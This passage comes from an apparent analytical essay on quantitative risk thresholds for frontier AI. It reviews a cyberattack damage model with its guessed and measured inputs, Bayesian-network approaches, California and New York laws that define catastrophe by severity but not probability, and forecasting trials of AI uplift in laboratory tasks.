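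The scores measure how closely the documents follow SaferAI's idea of good risk management, which includes the kind of quantitative modeling SaferAI develops. They don't show how carefully a company behaves, and the evaluation came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. But the finding on risk tolerance needs little interpretation, because anyone can check that the number is missing from a framework.

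Stelling and colleagues give a good reason for wanting a numerical tolerance. Outsiders would notice if a company raised its published tolerance from 0.1% to 0.5%, but the company could loosen its idea of "acceptable" by the same amount without editing a word.

### A worked model of cyberattacks

Outside researchers have tried to supply the missing numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, look for minimum thresholds that all developers could share. Their most complete attempt concerns cyberattacks, and it goes as follows:

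1. **Start with the damage from cybercrime without AI.** They use an estimate of $500 billion a year.
2. **Divide it among ten kinds of attack.** For each kind, damage is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the cost of a successful attack.
3. **Add the attacks that AI makes possible.** Each kind gets some extra attempts, with their own chance of success.
4. **Adjust for who can use the model.** The same model does more damage if anyone can download it than if only vetted customers can use it.
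5. **Compare the result with a limit.** They use $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from California law.

In the risk model, large companies face 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks a year without AI. Half succeed, costing $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed, for another $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra damage comes to $67.9 billion a year if the AI is open to the public.

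| Who can use the model | Extra damage per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download and modify | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target auditors could check and don't claim that any existing safeguard meets it.

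### Which inputs are measured

Only two of the model's main inputs have much evidence behind them:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage without AI | $500 billion | A published estimate from surveys and security spending, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Success of Mythos Preview in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network | 6 of 10 tries | Measured by the UK's AI Security Institute |
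| Division of the damage among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Guesses, adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20% | Guesses |
| Success of the extra attempts, apart from the two kinds based on the simulation | 0.1% to 30% | Guesses |
| Vetted customers' access, compared with the public's | 0.1% to 9%, depending on the attacker's skill | Guesses |

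Applying even the measured success rate to real companies requires a guess, because they may have better defenses than the simulated network used to measure it. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the success rate by multiplying the chances of each step in an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They point out this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

If 8.4% is right, the estimated total falls only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because nearly three quarters of the damage comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes. By the same calculation, an AI that failed the simulated attack every time would still cause about $50 billion of extra damage. The dollar figure is therefore a weak indicator of whether an AI has crossed the line that the simulation is supposed to detect.

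The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders, which Anterola and colleagues think matters most for those common crimes. But it could underestimate harm because it counts only extra attempts. If AI also raised existing phishers' success rate from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion.

### The thresholds that came out

Under the proposed threshold for cyberattacks, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completes the whole simulated attack using a fixed amount of computing, regardless of dollar amounts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 tries and Mythos Preview in 6, while four earlier models never did. A shared threshold would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike. OpenAI's policy had a cyber threshold, which GPT-5.5 met, but Anthropic's had none.

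Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky try from deciding the result. With the type of interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, so the precaution has no effect. The number of tries matters more, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten and staying below the threshold.

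They give no number for biological weapons. Almost nobody attempts sophisticated attacks, nobody has observed one succeed from start to finish, and the death toll is hypothetical, so there is nothing to check an estimate against. They describe the expert judgments a threshold would need and say these don't exist yet.

One proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. The measure of progress is an index of benchmark scores, on which Claude models had gained about 16 points a year. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, made in 134 days, works out at about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend and below the threshold.

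The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which describes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for "several months". Anterola and colleagues read that as three months, because three months at five times the usual pace gives as much extra progress as a year at twice the pace, which is close to Anthropic's threshold. The five-times rule would be easy to audit but very lenient, because a company could keep up four times the usual pace for five years without triggering it.

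### Networks of causes, and what nobody has solved

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack gives the right total only if the estimate for each step assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and gets through each of three steps 90% of the time, while the rest get through each step 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 18%, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.6%. The real chance of getting through all three is 7.4%, nearly 13 times higher, because attackers who pass one step are more likely to pass the others. Giving each step to a separate assessor, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, makes this mistake more likely unless each assessor knows which attackers have reached that step.

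*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for this problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. In the example, "skilled attacker" would have arrows to all three steps. When there is new evidence, such as a test showing that AI writes more convincing emails, the analyst changes one part and the probabilities in the rest of the network are recalculated.

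The white paper applies the idea to phishing, which it breaks down into measurable factors, such as how well AI personalizes a message. It proposes no threshold, but it calls for quantitative ones, "so that we know when we are approaching them", and criticizes companies for relying on benchmarks with little connection to the harm.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a report by some of the same researchers on a workshop with 22 experts, also lists the limits of Bayesian networks. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't easily show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. It also needs many probabilities. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, and experts seldom have data for more than a few.

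Their open questions fall into five groups: how to structure a risk model, how much it should cover, how to combine evidence, how to test and update it, and who should run it. Several are obstacles to any numerical threshold:

- **Different structures:** There is no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which risk. If two teams model the same attack differently, nobody can easily tell whether their numbers disagree.
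- **Hidden connections:** A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related. Most current models assume that none are.
- **Poor records:** Reports of cyberattacks usually don't record whether the attackers used AI.
- **A disappearing baseline:** Once most attackers use AI, nobody will know how much damage they would have done without it.

The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models already calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modeling, but according to the workshop report, nobody agrees on what those methods are.

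### Laws that count the dead but not the odds

Two American state laws specify how severe a catastrophic AI risk must be, but not how likely. California's SB 53 covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses similar figures. Jackson and colleagues summarize the Californian definition as risks that "could plausibly contribute" to such an event. One company could take that to include a chance of 1 in 100,000, while another could ignore anything below 1 in 100.

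Lawmakers have a decent reason for the difference. After an incident, a court can count the victims and add up the damage, but it can't observe how likely the incident was beforehand. It would have to compare any percentage in the law with an estimate, probably one made by the company.

California's law also gives companies a reason to stay vague. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A prosecutor could try to enforce a promise such as "we accept at most a 0.1% chance", so a company would face much less legal risk by writing "we keep risk at an acceptable level". Without a required format, the low scores for risk tolerance will probably persist.

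Modeled risks are also hard to compare with these laws. Anterola and colleagues compare their $67.9 billion estimate with the law's $1 billion threshold, but their figure is a yearly total, made up mostly of crimes that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. They acknowledge the mismatch and call the $1 billion a rough reference.

In the paper's own inputs, only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion on average. The inputs imply about 0.0026 extra successes a year for those two combined, or a yearly chance of about 0.26%. Attacks through software suppliers cost $500 million on average, and the inputs imply about 0.35 extra successes a year. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, the yearly chance of an incident that large would be nearly 4%. So public access to the model would exceed the reference 68-fold as a yearly total, but would lead to an incident of the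 size the law describes perhaps once in 25 to 400 years. The law does not set a probability above which that risk is too high.

### Unearned authority or a chance to correct

People who distrust these models can point to their false precision. Anterola and colleagues give their total as $67.90 billion, although the range for the damage without AI could by itself put the total anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. They warn readers not to base release decisions on their values without independent validation, but a minister or journalist who repeats "$68 billion" is unlikely to repeat the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same danger in percentage estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and the cyber model contains far more guesses than a single percentage does.

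These estimates rest on guesses, but a reader can find the guesses and change them. Anterola and colleagues consider one conclusion solid, that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion of damage a year, and they support it by varying their inputs mostly one at a time. But if defenders using AI cancelled out all the extra common crime, the 8.4% success rate were right, and the damage without AI were $100 billion, the total would be about $0.55 billion. All three are unlikely to be true together, but a reader can see what would have to be true for the conclusion to fail, which isn't possible with a rating of "low".

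People can also check numerical forecasts against what happens. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters came closest for the AI group, with 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40%. It would have been impossible to compare their accuracy if they had all predicted only that AI would "significantly help".

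Afterwards, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, which moved the median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. But the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have followed the group.

The correction applied only to the testable part of the forecast, and only for models from mid-2025. No trial can show whether 0.2% is right for the outbreak itself. The strongest argument for a numerical model of a catastrophe is therefore that people can measure and replace some of its parts, such as the laboratory tasks, one by one.

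Outsiders can correct such an estimate only if they can see the assumptions behind it. In the cyber model, limiting access to vetted customers results in $0.32 billion of damage a year, below the $1 billion reference. If attackers still had a little more than three times as much access as the model assumes, the total would exceed $1 billion. A company that ran such a model on its own product and published only "below $1 billion" would gain the authority of a number while giving nobody the means to correct it.
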